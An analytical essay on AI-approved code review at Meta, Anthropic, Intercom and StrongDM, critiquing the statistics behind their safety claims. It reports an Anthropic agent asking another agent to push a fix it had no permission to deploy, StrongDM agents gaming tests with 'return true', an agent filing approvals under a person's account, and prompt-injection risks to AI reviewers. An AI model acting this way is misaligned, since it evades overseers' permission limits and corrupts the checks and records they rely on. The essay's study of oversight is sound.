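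If the deletion passes every check, it merges after a set time unless someone rejects it. An engineer's own change can take one of two shorter routes. If RADAR verifies it, the author may merge it immediately and a colleague reads it afterwards. If it also meets a stricter set of criteria, nobody has to read it. The password change qualifies for neither route, so a colleague reviews it in the ordinary way.

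Any of several checks could have stopped the login change, but a subtler version would be harder to stop. An experienced author might edit two lines in a file that has never caused trouble and isn't on the forbidden list, and describe the edit as a tidy-up. The change might pass both the list and the score, and stopping it would then depend on whether the AI reviewer understood what the two lines did.

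### How much a clean record proves

RADAR's 60-day rule is one of its more original features, but how much it can establish depends on how many changes a source has merged. If a source has merged *n* changes without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the 95 per cent upper confidence limit). A runbook with 300 clean merges could have a rate of 1 per cent, about six times the ordinary rate of 0.17 per cent that Abreu and colleagues measured in 2023. It would need about 1,800 clean merges to show that it is no worse than ordinary changes. Meta has not published the minimum number of merges it requires.

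The web-hosting company Vercel also reports a clean record in *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. In its trial, 671 changes that its agent rated low-risk skipped human review, and none had to be reverted. Vercel rightly gives an upper limit of 0.6 per cent for the revert rate, since the true rate could be anything from zero to about one in 170.

A runbook's record also becomes weaker evidence once the model running it or the code it is applied to has changed. Part of the record consists of human rejections, which stop accumulating when people stop reviewing changes, unless the company keeps sending them a sample of the automatic approvals.

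### One fiftieth of the incidents

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and it was reviewing up to 25,000 a day. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at one third the rate of other changes. Production incidents, meaning failures serious enough to need a formal response, occurred at one fiftieth the rate for other changes.

RADAR handles changes because they are unlikely to cause incidents, so they would have had a lower incident rate whoever reviewed them. The lower rate is therefore not proof that RADAR reviews code better than people do. An example from Adams and colleagues can be used to estimate how much lower the rate would have been anyway. In it, a risk score flags 10 per cent of changes and catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. Suppose there are 100,000 changes, of which 170 cause incidents. The score flags 10,000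 changes, including 102 of the 170, a rate of 1.02 per cent. The other 90,000 include the remaining 68, a rate of 0.076 per cent. Before any review, then, flagged changes are 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as unflagged ones.

RADAR's looser threshold gives a smaller ratio. In the 2023 test, the riskier half of changes accounted for 88.5 per cent of the incidents and the safer half for 11.5 per cent, a 7.7-fold difference. That leaves a factor of four to six to explain. The exclusions and the AI reviewer's preference for deletions, formatting and comments probably account for some of it, since a change that only edits comments cannot take down a website. Some may also come from the AI reviewer spotting real faults, but the published figures don't separate that effect from the others. They also don't break down the half-million changes by source, so nobody outside Meta can tell how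 many were fixed edits by a script and how many were code that a language model wrote.

Meta calculated both rates per change *reviewed*, including 203,570 changes that RADAR did not merge. Some of these may have merged later with a person's approval. Any that never merged could not have caused an incident, so including them makes the incident rate look lower. If none of the 203,570 merged, the incident rate per merged change would be about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes, and the revert rate would be a little over half of the rate for other changes.

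The comparison also depends on how safe the other changes were. If ordinary changes became more dangerous, RADAR's ratio would have improved even if RADAR itself had not. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Meta laid off about 10 per cent of its engineers in May 2026 and moved another 20 to 30 per cent of those in infrastructure and product teams to labelling data for AI training. A string of outages followed, including a fault that let anyone take over an Instagram account by asking an AI bot to change its email address. The Next Web quotes an internal post from April that year which warned that unchecked agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions". Neither report connects these failures with RADAR, and Meta withheld the dates of the RADAR study, so the periods may not overlap.

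Changes reviewed by RADAR caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the usual rate, but engineers reverted them at one-third of the usual revert rate. Some of those reverts were probably precautions. Still, this difference is what one would expect if RADAR selects changes whose faults do little harm, rather than changes without faults. That is reasonable for routine code. It would be a mistake to apply the one-fiftieth figure to code where a single fault is a disaster.

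Meta also loosened the threshold during the rollout, from the 25th percentile to the 50th. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer, but their figures can't show this because the incident and revert rates cover all 535,290 changes, with no separate rates for before and after the threshold was loosened. They also give the approval rate after the move (60.31 per cent) but not before it.

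RADAR reportedly cuts the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. DX's *What are code reviews even for* takes the figure to mean 3.3 times as fast, a reduction of about 70 per cent. If it means that human-reviewed changes take 330 per cent longer, the reduction is about 77 per cent. Either way, Meta is comparing easy changes with harder ones, which would have taken longer under any system.

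### What a perfect reader could have added

Selection undermines the comparison between RADAR and human reviewers, but not a simpler argument for RADAR. The changes merged without human review seem to have caused few incidents, and human review could have prevented at most those incidents.

Meta doesn't report how many incidents RADAR's changes caused, but the 2023 figures allow a guess. If other changes still caused incidents at a rate of 0.17 per cent, 535,290 of them would have caused about 900, and the same number of RADAR changes about 18, or one per 30,000 changes. Reviewers who spent five minutes on each RADAR change and caught every fault would have spent about 2,500 hours for every incident they prevented. Among the riskiest 5 per cent of changes in 2023, about one in 113 caused an incident even after ordinary review, so an extra hour of reading is worth far more there. If the incident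 rate has changed, my estimate would be off by a factor of several, but the conclusion would still hold.

 

Adams and colleagues offer their own reply to the worry that no human reads these changes. Experts at Meta examined every incident by hand and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This judgment deserves some weight because people who know an outcome usually overestimate how easy it was to foresee. But the experts worked for the company that built the system, and they knew which changes had gone wrong. A fairer test would mix the incident-causing changes with harmless ones, give them to reviewers who don't know which are which, and count how many they send back.

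Incident counts are also an incomplete measure of harm. They leave out any faults that engineers fix without declaring an incident and, like bug reports, they leave out undiscovered security holes. They also don't measure the loss of shared knowledge. Adams and colleagues think the benefits outweigh that loss for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but they expect this may change as it handles more.

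### What a randomised comparison would look like

PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine-learning library that began at Meta, has followed Meta. It now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). RADAR excludes open-source code, so Meta's figures are not evidence that the method works for code like PyTorch's.

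A fair comparison would take changes that RADAR has approved and randomly assign each one either to merge as usual or to wait for a person to review it. Both groups would contain equally safe changes, so any difference in incidents or reverts would be due to the human review. Meta would follow every change for the same length of time after merging, and would keep a change in its original group even if the reviewer had it rewritten or dropped. It would also have to treat similar changes from one runbook as a batch, because a single bad prompt can produce hundreds of copies of the same fault.

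The trial would be difficult because incidents are so rare. At the rate guessed above, Meta would need about 1.4 million changes in each group to have a good chance of detecting that human review halves the number of incidents. At RADAR's peak rate of about 15,000 approvals a day, the trial would take about six months, and people would have to read 7,500 changes a day that RADAR classifies as safe.

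Meta could get useful answers with less effort. It could count the serious faults that reviewers find in the human-reviewed group, so that it wouldn't have to wait for an outage to learn whether RADAR lets such faults through. Or it could run the trial only on changes just beyond the current threshold, where incidents should be more common and where the company has to decide whether to loosen the rule again.

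Meta has already run a trial of this kind on high-risk changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues took 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5 per cent and split them at random. Half went through ordinary review. For the other half, Meta assigned an extra reviewer who knew the code and warned authors who tried to merge without that person's approval. Authors could override the warning by giving a reason. Authors in the second group abandoned 13 per cent more changes, and 9.6 per cent more of the final versions scored below the high-risk threshold. Reviewers wrote 6 per cent more comments, and the time from submission to merging rose by less than half a per cent.

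Paraspatki and colleagues did not report incidents. At the 2023 rate, each group would have had about 70, enough to detect a reduction of roughly 40 per cent or more. A lower risk score is a doubtful substitute for a lower incident count, because an author can rework a change until its score falls without making it safer.

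## Anthropic: several AI reviewers and a codebase sorted by risk

Meta scores each change and keeps lists of files that its system may not touch. Anthropic instead sorts its codebase into risk tiers and decides how much of the review to automate for each tier. Code in the same tier gets the same kind of review because a fault in it would do similar harm. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, described the process in August 2026 in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*.

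By then Claude was writing about 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, and engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Clinton writes that once most engineers were running several agents at a time, the team could move only as fast as people could review. Anthropic now reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code", and a person must still approve every change to some codebases. Clinton does not name those codebases or say what share of changes merge without human review.

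The process has to deal with attackers as well as accidents. An attacker might hide instructions in something an agent reads, which is called prompt injection, and have it submit a malicious change. Or an agent might install a library that someone has tampered with. Clinton also expects ordinary security holes to become more common because there is more code. A risk score learned from past accidents, like Meta's, would help little against a deliberate attack, since the attacker would make the change look routine.

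### From a draft to an approval

Suppose an engineer asks Claude to build a feature that lets users share a conversation through a link. Claude works on a remote machine that can connect only to a short list of monitored services, so an injected instruction could make it send stolen data to only a few places. It follows a file of coding rules, which the security team updates whenever an agent discovers a new kind of bug. A plug-in also makes Claude check the code for common vulnerabilities as it writes.

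When Claude submits the change, several AI reviewers read it, each looking for a narrow class of problem. Each has its own context (the text a model has in front of it while it works) and can look up past incidents. Clinton thinks this works better than one reviewer with a very long prompt, which would spread its effort too thinly. If an attacker takes over one reviewer with a bad instruction in a document that only that reviewer read, another can still catch the problem. This is less certain if the attacker hid the instruction in the change, which all of them read. Clinton also says that the reviewers do not share blind spots. The developer paddo (2026) disputes this in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, arguing that every reviewer is the same model.

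Anthropic has not published what each reviewer looks for. The AI researcher Nir Zabari complained about this when the company launched its review product in March, as InfoQ reported in *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code*.

Static analysis tools scan the change too. They do not follow instructions, so a comment in the code telling reviewers to approve it has no effect on them.

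An AI reviewer that reports a fault must also write a proof that the fault is real, meaning a demonstration that a colleague can check rather than a mathematical proof. For the sharing feature, this might be a series of requests that could let one user open another's private conversation. Requiring a proof should reduce false alarms. But a reviewer that finds no fault provides no such proof, so the evidence for an approval is weaker than the evidence for a rejection.

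Another round of tests checks rules that must always hold, such as "user A can never read user B's data", and can send the change to a person for extra review. If the change is in a tier that Anthropic has automated and the reviewers find no fault, it can merge on Claude's approval. The system logs the approval with the signals and reasoning behind it, and people later read a sample weighted towards riskier approvals. A model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its verdict, but the log is still useful after an incident because an investigator can search it for other approvals that relied on the same wrong assumption.

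### Which changes still need a code owner

In July, Willison (2026) interviewed Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on Claude Code, for *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. They said that a code owner must approve every change to the core of Claude Code and to its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in each session. Claude increasingly reviews changes to the product's "outer layers" on its own.

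*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that by October the team had a classifier that reads each change and determines whether it needs zero, one or two human approvals. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval. In paddo's summary, these include billing, the auto-updater and the files that control the automated checks, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The auto-updater and the check files fit the definition of critical code well, because a broken auto-updater could keep its own repair from reaching customers, and a bad edit to the check files could switch off the tests for every later change.

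Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* similarly calls for domain experts to review security-sensitive code and trust boundaries, the places where a program receives untrusted data or requests. It also warns that the next model may change what people are needed for.

Wang says the team wants to reduce human review further, so that most changes merge with at most one person involved, "who can be the author", and with no increase in reverts or incidents. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes the goal similarly. If that one person is the author, nobody else has reviewed the change, and the author may not have read it closely either, since Claude writes about 90 per cent of the team's code.

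Even when a colleague approves a change, they may have read it only lightly. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, reports that for most of the team's changes the human reviewer skims for obvious problems and breaches of design principles, and assumes the AI reviewers have established that the code works. The author remains responsible for any bugs after release. This division of labour is sensible if the AI reviewers are good, but it makes the number of human approvals a poor measure of how much code people have read. It also reduces the team's shared knowledge of the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in mind.

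Wang reports that merged changes more than doubled from June to September, and that the share engineers later reverted fell by over 40 per cent. If the number of changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 per cent, the number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth. The lower share is good news, but it is hard to credit to the review process alone, because the models that wrote the code may also have improved over those months.

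Anthropic sells much of what it describes here. In March, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) told customers that the product would not approve changes, because "that's still a human call". By 24 November, Osmani's *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026) listed an agent called Claude Approvals, in a trial version. Customers set the agent's limits in a policy file and in GitHub's branch protections, the rules that a change must satisfy before it can merge. Anthropic separately advises customers to have those rules require a code owner's approval.

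### How a new AI reviewer earns trust

At Anthropic, a new AI reviewer starts in what Clinton calls shadow mode. It posts comments, and people decide what to do about them. The security team also tries to get malicious changes past it. Once the reviewer is allowed to approve changes by itself, people keep checking a sample of its decisions.

Shadow mode reveals false alarms well, because an engineer who looks into a mistaken comment can report the mistake. It reveals a missed fault only if somebody else notices the fault. Wu told Willison that the Claude Code team stopped requiring human reviewers for certain files once Claude was "catching 100% of the issues there". That can only mean 100 per cent of the issues that came to light. If the human reviewers were skimming during the trial, the figure would have left out any fault that both they and Claude missed.

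A long trial reduces this problem because some missed faults will eventually cause incidents, and Wu said that the team took more than six months to reach this point. The team also adds the changes behind each incident to a test set. New versions of the reviewer must not do worse on this set, and the team tests new models before switching to them. In use, the reviewer also failed in a way that a count of missed faults would not have shown. InfoQ reports that one change went through more than fifty rounds of AI review overnight, and paddo reports that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink.

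Planted faults avoid the main weakness of shadow mode because the team knows where they are, but it takes many of them to establish a high catch rate. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 86 per cent would still catch all of 20 planted faults about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). So if a reviewer catches all 20, the team can conclude only that the reviewer's catch rate is at least about 86 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. If the 20 faults were of four kinds, five of each, the lower bound for any one kind would be about 55 per cent. Establishing a catch rate of at least 99 per cent would take about 300 planted faults, all caught.

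Even that guarantee covers only faults like the planted ones. A security team can plant only the attacks it thinks of, and a real attacker looks for something the reviewer has not been tested on. The team also has to mix in harmless changes to count false alarms.

People can check a random sample of real approvals without having to guess what faults will look like. The limit of about 3/*n* for the clean records of Meta's runbooks applies here too. If people check 300 approvals and find no bad ones, the error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or 100 bad merges in 10,000. The table shows the limits for other clean samples and how long people would need to read them at 20 minutes per change.

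| Approvals checked, none bad | Highest error rate still possible | Bad merges in 10,000 | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 per cent | 295 | 33 hours |
| 300 | 1.0 per cent | 100 | 100 hours |
| 500 | 0.6 per cent | 60 | 167 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 10 | 1,000 hours |

Reducing the possible error rate by a factor of ten takes ten times the reading. A small sample can therefore reveal that a reviewer has gone badly wrong, but showing that its mistakes are very rare takes a much larger one. Wang reports that more than 30,000 changes a day were landing in Anthropic's main codebase in September. If AI reviewers approved a third of them unaided, an error rate of 0.1 per cent would let through ten bad changes a day. That might be tolerable for routine code, but not for code that verifies signatures.

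These figures hold only if the people who check the sample recognise every bad approval. If they recognise 60 per cent, a sample of 300 in which they find none is still compatible with an error rate of about 1.7 per cent. The count also has to start again when the model changes, as with Meta's runbooks.

The figures also hold only if every approval is equally likely to be checked, but Anthropic's sample is weighted by risk. Suppose Claude approves 9,000 low-risk and 1,000 medium-risk changes in a month. A simple random sample of 300 would include about 30 medium-risk changes, and even if all 30 were good, as many as 95 of the 1,000 could still be bad. If people instead read 200 medium-risk and 100 low-risk changes and found nothing wrong, no more than about 15 medium-risk changes could be bad, but up to 270 low-risk ones could. Weighting the sample this way makes sense if faults in low-risk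 code are easy to fix. The errors people find then have to be weighted too, because one bad approval among the 100 low-risk changes represents about 90 in the whole month, while one among the 200 medium-risk changes represents five.

### What Anthropic's two figures measure

Clinton reports that the share of changes receiving substantive review comments has risen from 16 to 54 per cent, and that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service.

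Anthropic had already published the first figure in March, when it launched the review product, so it does not describe how the August process performed. The figure also measures how often reviewers comment, but a comment may be wrong, and a change without one may still contain a fault that every reviewer missed. According to the March announcement, engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of the findings as incorrect. This suggests that few comments are wrong, although engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it.

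Larger changes probably account for some of the rise. The AI reviewers found something in 84 per cent of changes over 1,000 lines and in 31 per cent of those under 50 lines, and output per engineer had tripled in the preceding year. But size cannot explain the whole rise, because even the rate for small changes is nearly twice the old figure. At least one finding was clearly valuable. A one-line change that looked routine would have broken a live service's login system, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem themselves.

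The estimate of a third is more relevant because it concerns bugs that did real harm. These bugs had got past whatever checks Anthropic used at the time, including any human review, so the estimate is evidence that AI reviewers catch faults that people miss. That is a good reason to add AI reviewers. But a company that wants to remove its human reviewers needs to know what share of the faults found by people would also be found by AI, and Clinton doesn't give that figure.

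The estimate may also be too high because the AI reviewers can look up past incidents. Unless Anthropic removed those records before the test, the reviewers may have had access to the answers. Clinton does not describe how the company ran the test. Even if the estimate is accurate, about two thirds of the bugs would have got through.

### Intercom approves a fifth of its changes automatically

Clinton cites Intercom, a customer-service software company, as having reached a similar conclusion. *AI is approving our pull requests*, published by Intercom in April 2026, reports that agents produce over 93 per cent of the changes in the company's two main codebases, and that AI approves 19.2 per cent of all changes with no human reviewer. AI evaluates about 60 per cent of changes, so it approves roughly one in three of those it evaluates. According to DX, automatic approvals have kept growing since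 then.

Intercom gives more detail than Anthropic about how it divides the work. One agent checks whether the author has described the problem well, and another checks whether the edit does what was described. Others look at safety, logic and known bad patterns, and trace what the edit will affect elsewhere in the program. When Intercom tried the system on old changes, the system flagged a single line of new wording on a page. The engineers took this for a false alarm, but the new wording contradicted a validation rule in another part of the code.

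The system refuses to approve large changes and tells the author to split them up. Small changes are easier to understand and roll back, so the rule would be useful even without AI review. But it could encourage engineers to divide a risky change into pieces that each look harmless, leaving the reviewer to work out what the pieces do together. Any engineer can still ask for a human reviewer, and whoever ships a change must watch it go live and be ready to undo it.

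Intercom first tested the system on just over 100 changes, and engineers reverted none of them. By the same arithmetic as before, the true revert rate could still be about 3 per cent. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 changes were written and put into production with no human involved, but Intercom does not say how many it later reverted. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates describes a larger trial at the messaging company Customer.io, which had no production incidents after 500 AI approvals. The true incident rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, more than three times the rate at which ordinary changes caused incidents at Meta in 2023.

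Customer.io sorts changes into routine, structural and critical ones, and leaves the critical ones to people. It decides how complex and risky a change is before it looks at the tests, so good tests can raise confidence in a complicated change but cannot move it into an easier class. This is a sensible precaution because an author agent can produce any number of tests.

Engineers at Intercom reverted 0.53 per cent of AI-written changes to the backend, the part of the software that runs on the company's servers, and 5.39 per cent of those written by people. These rates compare changes by who wrote them, not by whether an AI or a person approved them. Agents write nearly all the code, so the changes that people still write themselves may well be the hardest ones.

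Downtime from faulty changes also fell by 35 per cent while the number of deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds. This is an improvement for customers, but its cause is unclear. Intercom was changing much else during those nine months, and downtime depends on both how many bad changes get through and how quickly engineers roll them back.

### An agent that asked another agent for help

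An AI reviewer is of little use if the author agent can get around it. Clinton describes one agent that tried, an incident-response agent at Anthropic. When an alert goes off, it reads the logs, looks for the cause and sometimes drafts a fix. It has permission to read production logs, write new documents and post in the company's chat channels, but not to put the fix into production.

After Anthropic moved the agent to a newer model, the agent used the company's Slack to ask a second Claude agent, which could write code, to push the fix. Nobody had told the first agent to do this. A human review gate stopped the fix, as Anthropic had intended.

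The first agent stayed within its permissions, which included posting messages, but its effects also depended on what other agents would do at its request. Anthropic had also relied partly on a belief about what the agent would try, and the new model made that belief out of date. Clinton concludes that a company should limit a model's access and actions rather than rely on the instructions it gives the model or on its beliefs about what the model can do. If the second agent's account cannot release code without approval, even a persuasive request from the first agent will not get unapproved code released.

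Anthropic still lets its agents talk to each other on Slack, where people can see them. Each agent is supposed to have its own identity and only the permissions its job requires. A central security system logs every message, approval and tool use, and raises an alert if an agent misbehaves. But it was a human review gate that stopped the fix. In a tier that needs no human approval, the same request would have faced only the AI reviewers and automated tests, so the company has to consider what its agents can do together before it removes human approval from a tier.

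Agents also need to be prevented from changing the rules that govern their own review. Osmani describes a Claude Code command, `/ship`, that submits an engineer's change and then deals with failed tests and reviewers' comments. The command will not commit edits to the files that instruct Claude and its reviewers, or to the folder where GitHub keeps the settings for automated checks. An engineer has to commit those edits by hand.

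None of these limits work properly if an agent acts under a person's name. Adam Manji, the technical lead at the financial start-up Bashi AI, audited his company's merges and found 263 that required a second person's approval. For 71 of them, the only approvals were ones a coding agent had filed from his account. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated summary of his paper, adds that GitHub recorded each one as Manji's own decision. He couldn't tell them apart either, because he had kept no record of which approvals he had decided himself. GitHub prevents its own Copilot agent from approving changes in this way, but not other companies' agents that use a person's login.

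## StrongDM: shipping code that nobody reads

Meta, Anthropic and Intercom all have people review some of their code. In July 2025 StrongDM set up a team whose code nobody would review. The company sells software that controls which employees and programs can access a business's servers and databases. The team's three members were Jay Taylor, Navan Chauhan and Justin McCarthy, who was StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) gives the team's two rules: people may not write the code, and they may not review it.

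McCarthy calls the result a software factory. People describe what the software should do, and agents write the code, test it and revise it until it passes. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) links this to the "dark factory", a plant where robots work with the lights off because they do not need to see.

Access checks are critical code, because an error can leak data and a rollback can't undo the leak. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison visited the team in October 2025. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) writes that security software is the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code. In a later conversation, he called the rules "clear insanity", but thought a security company trying them was worth watching closely.

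### Tests the agent cannot see

McCarthy reports that the team made little progress until it added tests, and that the agents then took shortcuts to pass them. One shortcut was to write `return true`, which makes a function return true whatever the input.

Suppose an agent has to write the check that decides who may open a payments database. One test confirms that Ana, who works in payments, gets in, and another confirms that Ben, who works in sales, does not. The agent could write code that looks up each person's team. It could also write `return user == "ana"`, which admits only Ana but still passes both tests. If the agent can edit the tests, it can also change the expected answers to match whatever its code does.

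StrongDM therefore tests its software with scenarios, which are stories about a user's whole task, often stored outside the codebase where the agents writing the code cannot see them. In one, Chloe joins the payments team and opens the database. In another, Ana moves to sales and loses her access. The one-line shortcut fails both. The agent has never seen Chloe's name, so it cannot add her to the code as a special case, and the practical way to pass is to write the general rule. Willison compares this to hiring an outside team of testers. McCarthy compares it to a holdout set in machine learning, which is a set of examples that developers keep out of training to check whether a model has learned the pattern or memorised the answers.

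A holdout set gives a fair score only if its results do not influence the training. But StrongDM's *The Principles* describes a loop that feeds results back to the agents and runs until the holdout scenarios pass. If an agent learns that its code failed in a scenario where somebody changed teams, it can patch that case and try again. After enough rounds, it may have fitted the code to the scenarios without reading them. A second set of scenarios, used once before release, would guard against this, but *The Principles* does not mention one.

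Chauhan (2026), in *How to Build Your Own Software Factory*, acknowledges the risk that an agent will learn to satisfy the test system instead of the user. He also wants agents to be allowed to finish without changing anything. Otherwise, he writes, an agent that receives a report of a non-existent bug will invent a bug and fix it.

### Copies of Slack and Okta

StrongDM's software works with other companies' services. Running thousands of tests an hour against them would exceed their usage limits and could look like an attack, so the team had agents build imitations, or "digital twins", of Slack, Jira, three Google products and Okta, which keeps companies' lists of employees and the groups they belong to.

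As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it write a program that answers requests as the service does. Taylor refined this mainly by requiring each twin to work with the service's popular client libraries, the ready-made code other programs use to communicate with it. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds that the team compares each twin with the live service until it finds no more differences.

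These comparisons matter because agents write both the twin and the product. If they misread the documentation the same way both times, the two programs would work together and every scenario would pass. A library that already works with the real service would probably expose the mistake. Chauhan warns that a twin can also go out of date. If Okta changes how it answers a request, the scenarios will keep passing against the old behaviour until somebody repeats the comparison.

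Simulated users run through the scenarios, and a language model can judge the results. The score, which McCarthy calls "satisfaction", is the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. If the team runs 200 scenarios five times each and 970 of the 1,000 runs are satisfactory, the score is 97 per cent. The team adopted this measure because much of its software contains AI agents, whose behaviour varies from run to run.

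That is reasonable for a chat assistant, but a 97 per cent score is weak evidence that an access check works. The 30 bad runs could be scattered across many scenarios, or they could all come from six that fail every time, including one in which a dismissed employee keeps her access. StrongDM's rule that the scenarios must pass and stay passing is stricter than an average, although a model may still determine what counts as a pass.

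All this testing is expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room to improve. Willison puts that at $20,000 a month per engineer and says the method would interest him far less at that price.

### The case nobody wrote

Suppose the agents replace the shortcut with a proper check, which queries Okta to see whether a person belongs to the payments group. The check saves each result and uses it if Okta does not respond, so that people can keep working. Every scenario passes, including one in which the connection to Okta fails and the payments staff can still work, and another in which an employee is dismissed and loses access at once.

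Then the connection fails at 9:55 one morning. At 10:00 the company dismisses Ana and removes her from the payments group. When she tries the database at 10:05, the check gets no reply from Okta, so it uses yesterday's answer and lets her in.

Nobody had written a scenario that combined a dismissal with a failed connection. The twin could have simulated it easily, but somebody had to think of it first. A person reading the code might also miss the problem, but they would have the line that falls back on the saved answer in front of them and might ask how old that answer could be. AI reviewers have a related weakness. They rarely flag a requirement that nobody thought to write down, according to *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026).

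Writing more scenarios helps, but there are too many combinations of conditions to cover. Thirty yes-or-no conditions that affect access can combine in more than a billion ways, and trying them all at 5,000 scenarios an hour would take over 24 years. Most combinations are harmless, but an attacker looks for the ones that aren't, so a good average over typical situations is weak evidence of security. A machine-checked proof can cover all the combinations at once, if somebody has stated the rule correctly.

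StrongDM's *Techniques* describes treating code like the weights of an AI model, the numbers inside it that people cannot usefully read, and judging it only by its outward behaviour. But code is much easier to read than weights, and reading it can reveal things that no scenario has triggered. StrongDM published the source of one factory product, cxdb, a store for agents' conversations with about 32,000 lines of code. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, spent a few minutes looking at a few files and found several likely faults, including places where the program silently ignored errors. The commenter was not certain that any was a bug. Someone apparently from the team replied, promising to set agents to work on the list and conceding that human experts could still generally beat the models.

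An older flaw in StrongDM's desktop app is a real example of one that ordinary user stories would miss. Walker's *CVE-2026-4387* (2026) describes how the app saved a user's login token and keys in an unencrypted file. Anyone who copied the file to another computer could open the app there as that user. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4387* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw as low severity because an attacker must first be able to read the user's files.

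Walker's firm reported the flaw in May 2025, before the AI team existed, so it is not evidence against the factory. A scenario in which somebody logs in and gets to work would have passed despite the flaw. A scenario about a thief might have caught it, and *The Principles* lists "adversarial use" among the things to learn from. Any engineers who reviewed the original code had let the flaw through, and Walker's team found it without the source code, by watching which files the app used.

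### Laycock and Houck on giving up review

Few companies go as far as StrongDM, but many are considering whether to stop reading every line. Rachel Laycock, technology chief at the consultancy Thoughtworks, and Brian Houck of the developer-analytics company DX debated this on a panel. Houck then wrote up his case for DX in August 2026, and Laycock (2026) replied in September with *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*.

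They agree that people cannot read everything agents produce. Houck adds that teams cause some of the burden themselves. In a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers, only 26 per cent said they always wrote a detailed description of the code they submitted for review. Smaller and better-explained changes would help, but probably not enough for a team whose agents write several times as much code as it can read.

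They also agree that review does more than find faults. Houck fears that automating it will cost teams the rest, while Laycock asks why they wait until the code is finished to do those things. Her alternatives are compared here with what StrongDM's scenarios can do:

| Purpose of review | What scenarios contribute | Laycock's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Catch faults in behaviour that somebody thought to describe | Automated tests and security scans |
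| Considering other solutions | Test only the solution the agents chose | Discuss the options before building |
| Sharing knowledge | Record what the system should do, but not how it does it | Work in pairs |
| Teaching junior engineers | Very little | Let them work with experienced engineers |
| Keeping the design consistent | Nothing, unless poor design affects behaviour | Design together, then check the main rules automatically |
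| Taking responsibility for the code | Nothing | Have the team build and run it together |

Laycock is most persuasive about considering other solutions before the code is written, because a reviewer who prefers a different design has to ask for finished work to be thrown away. Osmani describes an engineer, Kun Chen, who has moved nearly all his effort to planning. Chen writes detailed plans, leaves agents to work on them for hours and ships around 40 pull requests a day, mostly without reading the code. An automated gate checks each pull request before it merges. But Chen works alone, so he has no colleagues who need to learn the system.

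Her case is weaker on shared knowledge. A design meeting covers the decisions that people expect, but an agent makes many more while it writes. A team could easily never have discussed the fallback to a saved answer, for example. Pairing also takes two people's time, so it does not solve the shortage of hours. Laycock shares Houck's worry that teams will understand less and less of their own software, but doubts that compulsory pull requests do much to prevent this. She is probably right where reviewers approve changes without reading them.

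They disagree more about AI reviewers. In Houck's research, developers wanted AI to catch security problems and flag risky changes, but not to merge code or take final responsibility. Laycock thinks that replacing the human reviewer with an AI keeps a ceremony that teams should question. She would still ask an experienced person to look at a change that crosses a sensitive security boundary, could do widespread harm or leaves the team unsure. Houck also wants to save people's attention for high-risk changes. Both would therefore want a person to read the code for an access check, and neither position supports StrongDM's rule for the kind of software the company sells.

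Chauhan himself prefers a factory in which the "scary stuff" waits for a person to check it, but that check can come after the planning stage, before any code is written.

Responsibility is harder to move to an earlier stage. Stanford Law School says that nobody at StrongDM reviewed the code, wrote the tests or built the imitation services, which makes it difficult to trace a failure to a person. StrongDM, however, says on its blog that humans define the scenarios the system must handle. Both accounts could be true if people outline the scenarios and agents turn them into tests. Chauhan accepts that engineers remain answerable for what they ship. But if the check let Ana in after her dismissal, nobody on the team could explain why without first reading the code.

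### How the products have fared

No public figures seem to exist on defects, outages or security holes in the factory's products. At least one of them, StrongDM ID, has reached the market. StrongDM presents this identity service for people and AI agents as the AI team's work. Yubico (2026), which makes physical security keys, announced in March that its technology would work alongside StrongDM ID. The announcement shows commercial interest but not how well the code works.

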